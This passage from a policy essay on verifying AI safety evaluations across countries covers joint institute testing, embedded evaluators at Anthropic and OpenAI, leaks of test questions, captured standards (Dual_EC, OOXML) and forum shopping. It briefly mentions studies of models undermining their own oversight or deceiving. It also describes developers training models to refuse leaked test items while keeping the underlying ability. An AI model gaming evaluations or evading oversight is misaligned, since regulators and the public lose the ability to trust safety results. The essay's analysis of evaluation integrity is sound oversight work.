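In the second exercise, members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make the model ignore its safety rules. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of an AI grader when humans checked its work. A regulator in Nairobi would therefore learn rather little from a certificate based on English prompts. It is also a little unclear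 who took part in these exercises. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names nine participants in the language test, all the members except the United States, while Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email and web browsers. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in how any model scored. Singapore and South Korea later ran a follow-up on data leaks during routine office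 work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that automated and human graders could disagree because they interpreted the task and its context differently. Better software will not fully resolve these disagreements, since people in different countries have different ideas about what counts as private.

The network's July 2026 guidance covers only the easiest part of the field, existing tests that a computer can grade, mostly of what a model knows or can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out how to interpret the results. For the tests it covers, evaluators should record the exact version of the model, the company serving it, the settings and the code, and keep full logs. They should adjust their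 prompts on one set of questions and report results only on a separate set they have not looked at, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the total.

Under that last rule, a test with 500 questions leaves 100 to 150 for the final score. If a model's true score is 60 per cent, chance alone will put its result on 100 questions anywhere between about 50 and 70 per cent, 19 times out of 20. Two careful institutes that drew different questions could easily put the model on opposite sides of a pass mark. A recognition agreement would need to fix the number of questions and specify how to treat scores near the pass mark.

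The guidance offers advice to evaluators but has no procedure for approving them. Members have also not had to rely on each other's tests so far. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, each ran its own tests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said in February that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every member presumably advocates for its own interests, which is one reason to keep the network as a place for comparing methods rather than let it decide which laboratories' results count. It would also be a poor judge of Chinese laboratories, since China has no say in it.

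### Evaluators inside the companies

The most thorough outside evaluations of 2026 happened under private agreements with developers. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

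The first big test of these terms came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR used its right to disclose this by listing which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a reader would most want to see it. The redactions had been lighter earlier in the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages that the public version left out.

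On 27 November the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A legislature in one country has a serious finding about a company in another, but has to trust an evaluator whose terms of access were set by that company.

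In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The agreements allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

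Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own oversight. Apollo also has the right to explain its limits publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to employee-level access.

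A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before the developer fixes it. But if the delay lasts until after a model's release, the report comes too late to affect the release decision. The ban on results about internal models also matters, because a company's most capable models are often ones it has not released.

These agreements are a real improvement on developers evaluating themselves, but they let the developer choose its evaluator, which is the wrong arrangement for verification between countries. A browser maker can drop an authority whose certificates it doubts. Here, the evaluator knows that the developer can decline to invite it back if it dislikes the findings. The evaluators may well be honest anyway, but a foreign regulator has no way to tell. At a minimum, B would want to name some of the evaluators itself and settle before the test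 who may read the full report. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the full report, made with a random number as before, so that a court or regulator that later obtained the report could confirm that nobody had changed it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this kind of evaluation is ready to support formal auditing. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If so, auditors on an approved list would only be certifying opinions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify, with public reports. That would give a mutual recognition agreement something definite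 to recognise. But if developers alone decide what to claim, the problem of Windows 2000 recurs, so regulators would have to write at least some of the claims.

### Who keeps the questions

Publishing a test lets everyone check its quality, but developers can then train on the questions, either deliberately or accidentally by scraping them from the web. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models' scores barely fell. The network's guidance therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal called "selective disclosure", under which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive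 material such as questions about biological weapons.

Keeping test questions private gives power to whoever holds them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them and that Epoch was holding some back for an independent check. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but its competitors did not have the same access, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

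A leak can be harder to spot with safety tests, because the developer often wants a low score. If it knows which questions test for help with weapons, it can train its model to refuse those questions without removing the underlying ability. The keeper can also favour a domestic firm without leaking anything. The second joint exercise found that safeguards vary by language, so a keeper could choose the languages in which its own country's models behave best.

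Outsiders may also steal the questions. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed, but failed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and treats both incidents as near misses. METR is well known and takes security seriously. A keeper with the questions for forty countries would attract more determined thieves.

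One way to limit the damage from a leak is to divide the questions among several keepers in rival states, none of whom sees the others' share. Suppose three keepers each contribute n questions of similar difficulty, and a model that wasn't trained on them would get about 60 per cent right. If one keeper has leaked its questions to a developer, that developer's model should score differently on them than on the other two shares. Without a leak, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.24/n + 0.24/2n), or 0.6/√n. With 100 questions from each keeper, a gap of more than about 12 percentage points, or two standard errors, would be suspicious. With 400 each, the threshold is 6 points. The comparison can also expose a model trained to fail the leaked questions, because it would score unusually low on that share.

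The shares will never be equally difficult, but the keepers can correct for this by testing models from several developers. If every model does badly on the Chinese questions, those questions are probably harder. If only the Chinese models do well on them, the other keepers have grounds to ask why, since the questions might have leaked or been chosen with a bias. A careful cheat could stay under the limit by using only a few of the leaked questions, but would gain less.

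Keepers also need to retire test questions. Normally, when an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the developer can copy the questions as they pass through its computers. An enclave prevents this, so questions can be used for longer, but it cannot stop a keeper from passing them on by other means. Each keeper could publish a hash of its questions before the first test and release the questions when it retires them. Anyone could then check that the keeper used the questions it had committed to, and whether they were fair.

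That does not work for questions whose answers would help someone build a weapon, because nobody should ever publish those questions. Each keeper would instead have to let a few vetted experts from the other states read its retired weapons questions on its premises. Some governments may refuse even that, because a question about weapons can reveal what its author knows. If they refuse, a regulator would be relying on a secret test that no foreigner had examined, and should give little weight to a pass on it.

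## How technical standards are written and how they have been captured

The method for running a test and the format of the signed result must be public, even though the test questions may have to stay secret, because laboratories and regulators in many countries have to implement them. Whoever writes these standards can favour a firm or a state without holding any cryptographic keys. Two cases from the 2000s are unusually well documented. The US National Security Agency (NSA) got a random number generator with a suspected back door into American and international standards, and Microsoft got its document format approved in an international vote after losing the first ballot.

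### Three ways to write a standard

The IETF has no members and takes no votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue, and the group's chair decides when it has reached "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the technical objections, not on how many people support each side. If five engineers warn that a protocol will congest the network and a hundred others reply only that it is ready, there is no consensus. If an objector whose point the group has already answered recruits a hundred colleagues from the sales department who have nothing to add, the chair can still declare rough consensus. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an idea, partly because hums can't be counted.

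IETF participants must disclose any patents they know of that cover their own proposals. A protocol reaches the highest grade of standard only after at least two independent implementations have worked together. Anyone who disagrees with a working group chair's decision can appeal to the IETF's steering group and then to a separate architecture board.

This procedure is hard to capture by outnumbering opponents. Outlasting them is easier, because a company can pay engineers to attend for years, while an unpaid objector may give up. Resnick warns chairs not to mistake giving up for agreement, and concedes that IETF practice increasingly looks like voting. Much also depends on who the chair is. When the Snowden documents appeared in 2013, an NSA employee was co-chairing the research group that advises the IETF on cryptography. A participant asked for the co-chair's removal, and the head of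 the parent organisation refused.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works on computing standards with the IEC, its electrical counterpart. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. A country can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observer. ISO approves a draft if two thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Every state therefore has a formal say, which it does not have in the IETF. But each national body decides its vote in its own way, often through a committee that local companies can join for a fee, so a rich company can lobby dozens of small committees at once.

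In an industry consortium, companies pay to join and work under a charter that the founders wrote. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. It writes the standard for signed records of how an image or video was made and keeps the list of trusted certificate authorities. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation to host protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools. Paying members sit on the new foundation's board, which controls the budget and admits new projects, while each project's engineers keep control of its technical direction.

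Consortia write standards quickly because their members mostly want the same thing. The easiest way to capture a consortium is to found it, because the founders can settle the main questions in the charter before anyone else joins.

### How the Dual_EC back door works

Encryption keys are made from random numbers. A computer collects a little true randomness from sources such as the timing of physical events, and an algorithm expands it into as many numbers as the software needs. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys.

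The generator Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ and uses the x-coordinate of sP as the next secret.

Whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = dQ. That person could take an output, work out the point sQ and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, this reveals the next secret, and with it every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each x-coordinate, but a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities very quickly.

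*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes tests of this attack on real web encryption software. The testers had to substitute points for which they knew d, because nobody has published d for the official points. A small research cluster took under three seconds to break a connection that used one version of a library from the company RSA Security.

### Who objected to Dual_EC

By 2003 ISO had its own draft standard on random number generators, which did not include Dual_EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It sent a 153-page replacement, based on an unfinished American draft, that included Dual_EC with the NSA's points. ISO published a standard containing Dual_EC in 2005, and NIST published its own in June 2006 under the names of two NIST employees. Nothing published at the time identified the NSA as the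 source of the generator.

Bernstein and colleagues reconstructed the objections from emails, patent files and public comments.

| Date | Objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from | An industry engineer replied that the NSA had blocked a safer way of choosing it and did not allow him to discuss the idea publicly |
| January 2005 | Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom described the back door in a patent application | They apparently did not report it to the American committee, whose discussions they took part in |
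| 2005 | Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to that committee | The NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" |
| March 2006 | Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that the output was biased | NIST kept the bias |
| May 2006 | Two Dutch-based researchers improved his attack and called the generator insecure | NIST published the standard the next month |
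| August 2007 | Ferguson and Dan Shumow explained the back door at a large conference | NIST declined to withdraw the generator |

NIST lacked the expertise to overrule the NSA. In a draft section on how to choose a generator, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". Nobody was responsible for bringing the objections together or answering them. Gjøsteen wrote about bias, Ferguson wrote about the points, and Certicom wrote to the patent office. Gjøsteen's paper arrived after the deadline and is missing from NIST's official collection of public comments, although NIST acted on other late comments.

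NIST's one concession was an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but NIST recommended against doing so. Its testing rules also allowed laboratories to certify a product only if it used the NSA's points, so a company that wanted to sell certified software had to use them. In 2007 NIST defended keeping the generator by saying that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. This put the burden of proof on outsiders, who had no way to find out whether anyone did.

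Later revisions also needed scrutiny. Some users of the 2006 version mixed in extra data, which often stopped the back door from working. A March 2007 revision added a step that made the back door work again. The official reason for the step was to protect past outputs if someone stole the current secret, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this without helping an attacker.

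Most cryptographers considered Dual_EC dead by the end of 2007. In September 2013 newspapers reported on NSA memos that appeared to confirm the back door and called the push for international approval "a challenge in finesse". NIST advised against using the generator within days of those reports and later removed it from the standard. Dozens of commercial libraries turned out to still offer it, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default in RSA's library. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual_EC for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow, which is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA.

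### What would have stopped it

The NSA blocked the simplest defence, which was for the committee to publish a piece of text, hash it and turn the hash into the constant Q, so that nobody would know the secret value d. A general rule would be to reject any standard with an unexplained constant that outsiders cannot reproduce. Standards for AI evaluation will contain many such numbers, including pass marks and sampling rates, and a pass mark that one country's models happen to clear deserves the same suspicion as Q.

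This rule has limits. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) shows that the difficulty of sabotaging a standard depends on which justifications the public will accept. Suppose a designer knows of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million. By trying a million innocent-looking starting texts, the designer would probably find a weak curve whose derivation anyone could reproduce. Trying more texts would not have helped with Dual_EC, because each would have produced a point whose d was unknown. Setting a pass mark is more like choosing the curve, since its author can run the test first and then look for a respectable argument for the most convenient number.

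The IETF's duty to answer objections would also have helped. The obvious way to fix the bias was to output far fewer bits at each step, which would have closed the back door as well, even if nobody on the committee had known about it. The IETF's patent rule might have helped a little. It would have required Certicom's engineers to disclose their patent application if they had proposed the generator themselves, though they could have kept its contents secret until publication.

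ISO's members became more suspicious. When the NSA later proposed two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, experts from several allied countries asked for a fuller explanation of the designs and were not satisfied with the response. In 2018 the same ISO subcommittee that had approved Dual_EC dropped both methods, although the NSA got a narrower approval for them from another subcommittee. Distrust between states, which is usually an obstacle to verification, led here to the scrutiny that NIST's deference to the NSA had prevented.

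### How Office Open XML became a standard

In the mid-2000s some governments wanted to store documents in formats that no single company controlled, and in 2006 ISO approved one called OpenDocument. Microsoft wanted the same status for Office Open XML, the format used by Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

Microsoft's Office Open XML format went first to Ecma, an industry consortium in Geneva. Two Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee, whose task was to produce a standard fully compatible with Microsoft's formats. Apple, Intel and the British Library were among the members, but a redesign was never an option. The text grew to about 6,000 pages. Ecma then used its right to submit finished standards to ISO and the IEC on a fast track, which replaced the usual committee drafting with a one-month review and a five-month ballot.

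In Sweden, any company could join the national standards committee for about $2,500. *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reports that the committee's voting members rose from 9 to 34 in two weeks. The committee then voted 25 to 6 in favour of OOXML, with three abstentions. In its blog post *Open XML*, Microsoft admitted that an employee had emailed two partners asking them to join and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. Microsoft said that he withdrew the email within hours and that it did not affect the vote. It also said that IBM, which opposed the format, had been calling many of the same companies. The Swedish Standards Institute threw out the result because one participant had voted more than once, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007). There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

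Countries also joined shortly before the ballot closed. eWeek's *Expert* lists eleven that became participating members in that period, in addition to the 30 existing ones. Nine of the eleven voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained.

| | Needed to pass | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% (24 of 32) |
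| All votes against | At most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% (10 of 71) |

Abstentions do not count towards either percentage. Microsoft lost the first ballot even with the eleven newcomers. Without them, the vote among participating members would have been 8 to 14, or 36 per cent in favour.

The rules gave the format a second chance. Countries had sent 3,500 comments with their votes, and Ecma wrote 1,027 responses. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to go through the responses, which allowed a little over two minutes for each at eight hours a day. By South Africa's count, the meeting discussed 67 of them. The delegates voted 29 to none to settle the rest on a ballot form. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, without seeing a complete revised text. At the start of April, ISO (2008) announced that the format had passed and attributed the changed votes to the issues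 that Ecma and the delegates had addressed.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces the replies that the chief executives of ISO and the IEC drafted for their management boards. They called the complaint that nobody had released the final text "Correct but irrelevant", because the rules did not require one. They also answered the complaint that countries had too much to read in too little time, saying this was for each country to judge when it voted. South Africa had also objected to the influence of large multinationals over national bodies. The chief executives concluded that ISO and the IEC had followed the rules, and recommended going no further with the appeals.

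An appeal against OOXML needed the support of two thirds of both the ISO and IEC boards to go ahead. *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (Updegrove, 2008), a blog post by an American standards lawyer who had criticised the process, gives the IEC's figures. Of the 15 IEC board members, four supported hearing Brazil's appeal, three supported South Africa's and Venezuela's, and two supported India's. Several board members represented countries that had voted on OOXML itself. ISO's board also rejected the appeals, and the standard was published in November 2008.

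### Why stricter membership rules would not have been enough

Sweden's institute later required members to take part in the work before they could vote. ISO could have set a similar rule for countries, such as making new participating members wait a year. That would have been a good rule, because the newcomers also did harm after the ballot. The document formats committee needed at least half its participating members to vote on each decision. Updegrove (2007), in *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due*, found that eight of the eleven newcomers did not vote in a later ballot, and blamed them for stalling the committee's other projects. Rick Jelliffe, who also took part in the debate, replied that many countries that had joined earlier, including opponents of the format, were just as lazy.

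But a waiting period probably would not have changed the final result. Two of the newcomers, Ecuador and Venezuela, were among the eight participating members that voted no in March 2008, so the newcomers cast at most nine of the 24 yes votes. Without them the count would have been at least 15 to 6, or 71 per cent. The outcome changed because seven established members, including Britain, Japan and the Czech Republic, switched from no to yes.

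The national bodies switched their OOXML votes on the basis of a list of edits to a 6,000-page text. A rule against voting until the full text had been public for a few months would have been more useful, and so would a limit on what can go through the fast track. The IETF's requirement for working implementations would have been even harder to meet. In *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, Updegrove notes that the approved version differed substantially from the one in Office 2007, so even Microsoft's product did not yet implement it.

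Microsoft might still have won a slower vote. Some countries may have sincerely wanted the format documented, and NIST voted yes when the American committee approved it in 2008. But a better procedure would have forced supporters to defend a text that people had read, and an appeals panel with no members from countries that had voted would at least have heard the complaints.

A leading AI developer or chip maker could capture a verification standard by giving its own attestation format to a friendly consortium, which could then submit it to ISO as a finished text. The format might be good, and countries in a hurry would welcome it. They should still ask for a full public text and an implementation by a rival, preferably a foreign one, because a competitor's engineers will notice any feature that only the original company can provide.

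### Where AI standards are being written

The IETF's work is closest to the machinery that A and B need. Its attestation group published the architecture in RFC 9334 in 2023 and a general format for signed claims about a device in 2025. Engineers from Intel, Microsoft and the Chinese company Huawei helped write the architecture, so Americans and Chinese have already worked together on a description of attestation, though sanctions can complicate such work.

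A second IETF group works on transparency logs, and its architecture, SCITT, is now RFC 9943. It works much like the public logs for web certificates, but it records signed statements about any kind of product, and each log has its own policy on which statements to accept. Researchers at Microsoft did much of the writing, with colleagues from Arm and the German research institute Fraunhofer. The work began with software supply chains, but *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) cites it as a precedent for recording whether an AI agent had permission to act. Neither IETF group has settled how to identify an AI model or what a test score means.

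ISO and the IEC have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and covers how an organisation manages its AI. Under it, an auditor can certify that a company has the right procedures, but not that a particular model passed a particular test. In 2025 SC 42 added requirements for the auditors, and it has been working on a series about testing AI systems. Its advantage for verification is that China takes part on the same formal terms as the United States, which is not the case in the network of AI institutes.

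Europe's standards have more legal force. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards organisations, to write standards for the EU's AI Act, and the law will presume that a company following them complies with the matching requirements. Their joint committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. That November the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were not ready. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. Many of them presumably know the subject better than any civil servant does, but they are also writing the standards that their employers or clients will be judged against.

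Attestation has fairly mature standards for its formats, but the standards for evaluation mostly cover the paperwork around it. In late 2026, a company could correctly claim to follow several international AI standards without giving a foreign regulator any reason to believe its safety scores.

### What an Internet-Draft is worth

Companies have started to fill this gap, sometimes with documents that look more official than they are. In August 2026 the company Certisyn posted *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), labelled a "Cryptographic Verification Standard". It covers eight areas of how an organisation governs its use of AI, including access control and incident response, and has three levels of maturity. "Issuing partners" would sign monthly attestations and enter them in a public registry. A "protocol operator" would choose the partners, but the definitions do not identify the operator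 or specify who could replace it.

The document is an Internet-Draft. Anyone can post one on the IETF's website without review or support from a working group, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Every draft carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". This one's file name begins with "draft-hillier", after its author, which suggests that it is not a working group's draft, since those begin with "draft-ietf". The IETF has not approved the scheme or accepted Certisyn or anybody else as an issuer. Even an RFC may be only informational, as RFC 9334 is, and not a standard.

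Software can implement a draft standard that the IETF never approved. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a draft called Extended Random, which made web encryption software reveal more of its random output. The stated reason was that the US Defense Department wanted longer random values, though Bernstein and colleagues found no known attack that longer values would prevent. On a server using Dual_EC, the change would have cut the guesses needed to break a connection from about two billion to about 33,000. The IETF never adopted Extended Random, but RSA built it into its library as an option. Regulators who rely on a chip maker's attestation software will need to check what the software implements, including any options that no standards body approved.

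## Forum shopping among standards and governance bodies

Forum shopping means choosing, among rival bodies, the one most likely to give the answer one wants. For example, after one ISO subcommittee dropped the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers, the agency got a narrower approval from another. Developers can shop among evaluators, companies among standards bodies, and governments among international organisations. The harm depends largely on who suffers when a certificate is wrong.

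### Why the most lenient certifier is often a bad choice

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why choosing the most lenient certifier often backfires for a developer. A tough certifier is more likely to reject the product, but its approval is worth more because buyers believe it.

In their model, a sponsor who wants a product approved picks a certifier, which examines the product and approves or rejects it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. The sponsor can also make concessions to users, such as a lower price. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives a compact version in which a user gains a + b + c from the product, where a is the value that everyone can see, b is hidden quality that only the certifier discovers, and c is the sponsor's concession.

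Each certifier gives some weight, α, to the sponsor's profit, π(c). A certifier with α = 0 cares only about users. The certifier approves the product if a + b + c + απ(c) is at least zero, so an approved product has hidden quality of at least −(a + c + απ(c)). Users can't see b, but they know how lenient the certifier is. They adopt an approved product only if

a + c + E[b | b ≥ −(a + c + απ(c))] ≥ 0

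where the E term is the average hidden quality of the products that this certifier would approve.

Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and the sponsor earns 8 if users adopt the product, minus any price cut. For a fairly strong product, with a = −2, a certifier with α = 1 approves whenever b is at least −6, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Approved products then have an average b of 2, just enough to offset a, so users adopt. A certifier with α = 1.5 would approve everything, so users would learn nothing from its approval. They would expect to lose 2 by adopting the product and would refuse it.

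The sponsor of a weaker product, with a = −6, has to give something up:

| Product | Certifier's α | Price cut | Chance of approval | Users' average gain if approved | Sponsor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 6.4 |
| Weak | 1 | 0 | 60% | −2, so they refuse | 0 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Weak | 1 | 2 | 60% | 0 | 3.6 |

The weak product sells only if its sponsor goes to a stricter certifier or cuts the price, and here cutting the price is slightly more profitable. Lerner and Tirole find the same pattern more generally, with sponsors of attractive products able to use friendlier certifiers and concede less.

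### A test on 59 standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues compared this prediction with the rules of 59 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body's sponsor-friendliness by giving one point for each of four features: being a special interest group, having only companies as members, deciding by majority vote, and dating from after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body demanded, such as licensing patents free of charge or accepting binding dispute resolution.

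The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to demand less. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 points for sponsor-friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Friendlier bodies also tended to work in fields with more mature standards, which the researchers took as a rough sign of more attractive products.

This is decent evidence about how standards bodies position themselves, but it doesn't show any sponsor choosing between them. The sample left out bodies that had already failed, and only about five of the 59 required binding dispute resolution. The link was also much weaker among bodies with few competitors. This is consistent with the theory, because when there are few certifiers, a lenient one may have to demand large concessions to make its approval believable. AI evaluation has few established certifiers, so the weaker result is probably more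 relevant to it.

### Where the model fails for AI

In the model, users keep certifiers honest because they lose money on a bad product. A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI system is in roughly that position, but a company that buys a coding assistant is not if the certificate concerns whether the assistant would help somebody make a pathogen. A wrong certificate would then harm strangers who had no say in adopting the assistant. The buyer looks at a and c and hardly cares about b, so nothing stops the developer from choosing the certifier with α = 1.5, which approves everything.

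A badly written law can also encourage forum shopping. If a country admits any model with a certificate from any listed evaluator, buyers have no reason to ask how strict the evaluator was. Credit ratings had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Many investors' rules let them hold any security with a high enough rating, and banks shopped among the agencies for the best ratings on mortgage securities.

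The model also assumes that users know how lenient each certifier is. A regulator comparing two laboratories that use secret tests may not know this.

American developers can already choose among several evaluators. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the US government's institute has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Britain's institute and nonprofits such as METR also examine models by agreement with developers. A developer that expected a harsh report from one evaluator could give another better access, and outsiders might never find out. These voluntary agreements would make this easy, though no developer is known to have done it.

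### Who gains from a choice of forums

Governments shop for forums too. Political scientists call it "regime complexity" when several international bodies cover the same subject and none ranks above the others, so a decision in one does not settle the matter in the others.

Marc Busch argued in a 2007 article on trade disputes that governments choose where to file a complaint partly by where a precedent would be most useful to them later. In the 1990s the United States took its complaint about Canada's treatment of American magazines to the World Trade Organization (WTO) rather than use the two countries' regional agreement, which had an exemption for cultural industries. A win at the WTO could also help in disputes with other members. In a dispute over an AI test, a state might similarly avoid a worldwide ruling that others could later use against its own developers.

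Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that having many forums usually helps powerful states. They can afford to send lawyers and diplomats to all of them, and can start a new forum if they dislike the existing ones. After developing countries won a WTO declaration in 2001 on access to patented medicines, for example, the United States negotiated stricter patent rules in separate trade agreements, where each partner had to bargain alone. Overlapping rules also make it harder to show that a state has clearly broken one.

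Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, who edited the collection in which Drezner's article appeared, were less sure that the strong always win. A weak state or a campaign group can sometimes find a sympathetic forum that it would lack under a single body. For AI verification, however, Drezner's argument seems stronger, because only a few states have leading developers or make advanced chips, and a forum has little to verify once those states leave.

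### China's WAPI and New IP

In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security method. China's complaint about Wi-Fi security was fair, because the original encryption was easy to break. But WAPI's encryption algorithm was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get it only through selected Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors. Intel threatened to stop selling its wireless chips in China, the US government protested, and in 2004 China shelved the requirement.

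China then sought approval from ISO and the IEC, where WAPI faced a rival method from the IEEE, an engineering institute based in the United States. In January 2006 China published the secret algorithm, the kind of concession the Lerner-Tirole model predicts for a product that is hard to sell. The national bodies still rejected WAPI that March and approved the IEEE's method. China accused the IEEE of unfair tactics and appealed, without success.

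China lost the vote, but a few years later its regulators began approving phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and in 2010 Apple added WAPI to iPhones sold there. Manufacturers complied because they wanted to sell phones in China. The US or the EU could similarly get companies to adopt a test for AI models even if a standards body rejected it.

New IP is a clearer case of choosing a forum. In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese telecommunications operators and China's industry ministry asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, to start work on a new set of network protocols. They argued that existing protocols would not cope with uses such as holographic calls. The obvious place for this work was the IETF, where Huawei already had many engineers but would have had to answer detailed technical objections. At the ITU, governments have the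 final say, and many do not follow protocol design closely.

The IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the need, and warned against duplicating its work. Western governments also objected. Critics feared that the design would make it easier for states to cut off users, though the proposal was too vague for anyone to be sure. The ITU did not adopt the proposal, but similar ideas returned under other names.

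Even if the ITU had approved New IP, its backers would have had to persuade network operators to replace expensive equipment. The operators were the users in the model, and they would have borne the cost of a mistake. A lenient AI test faces no such barrier, because a developer can adopt it cheaply and advertise a passing result the same day.

### The forums open to AI verification in late 2026

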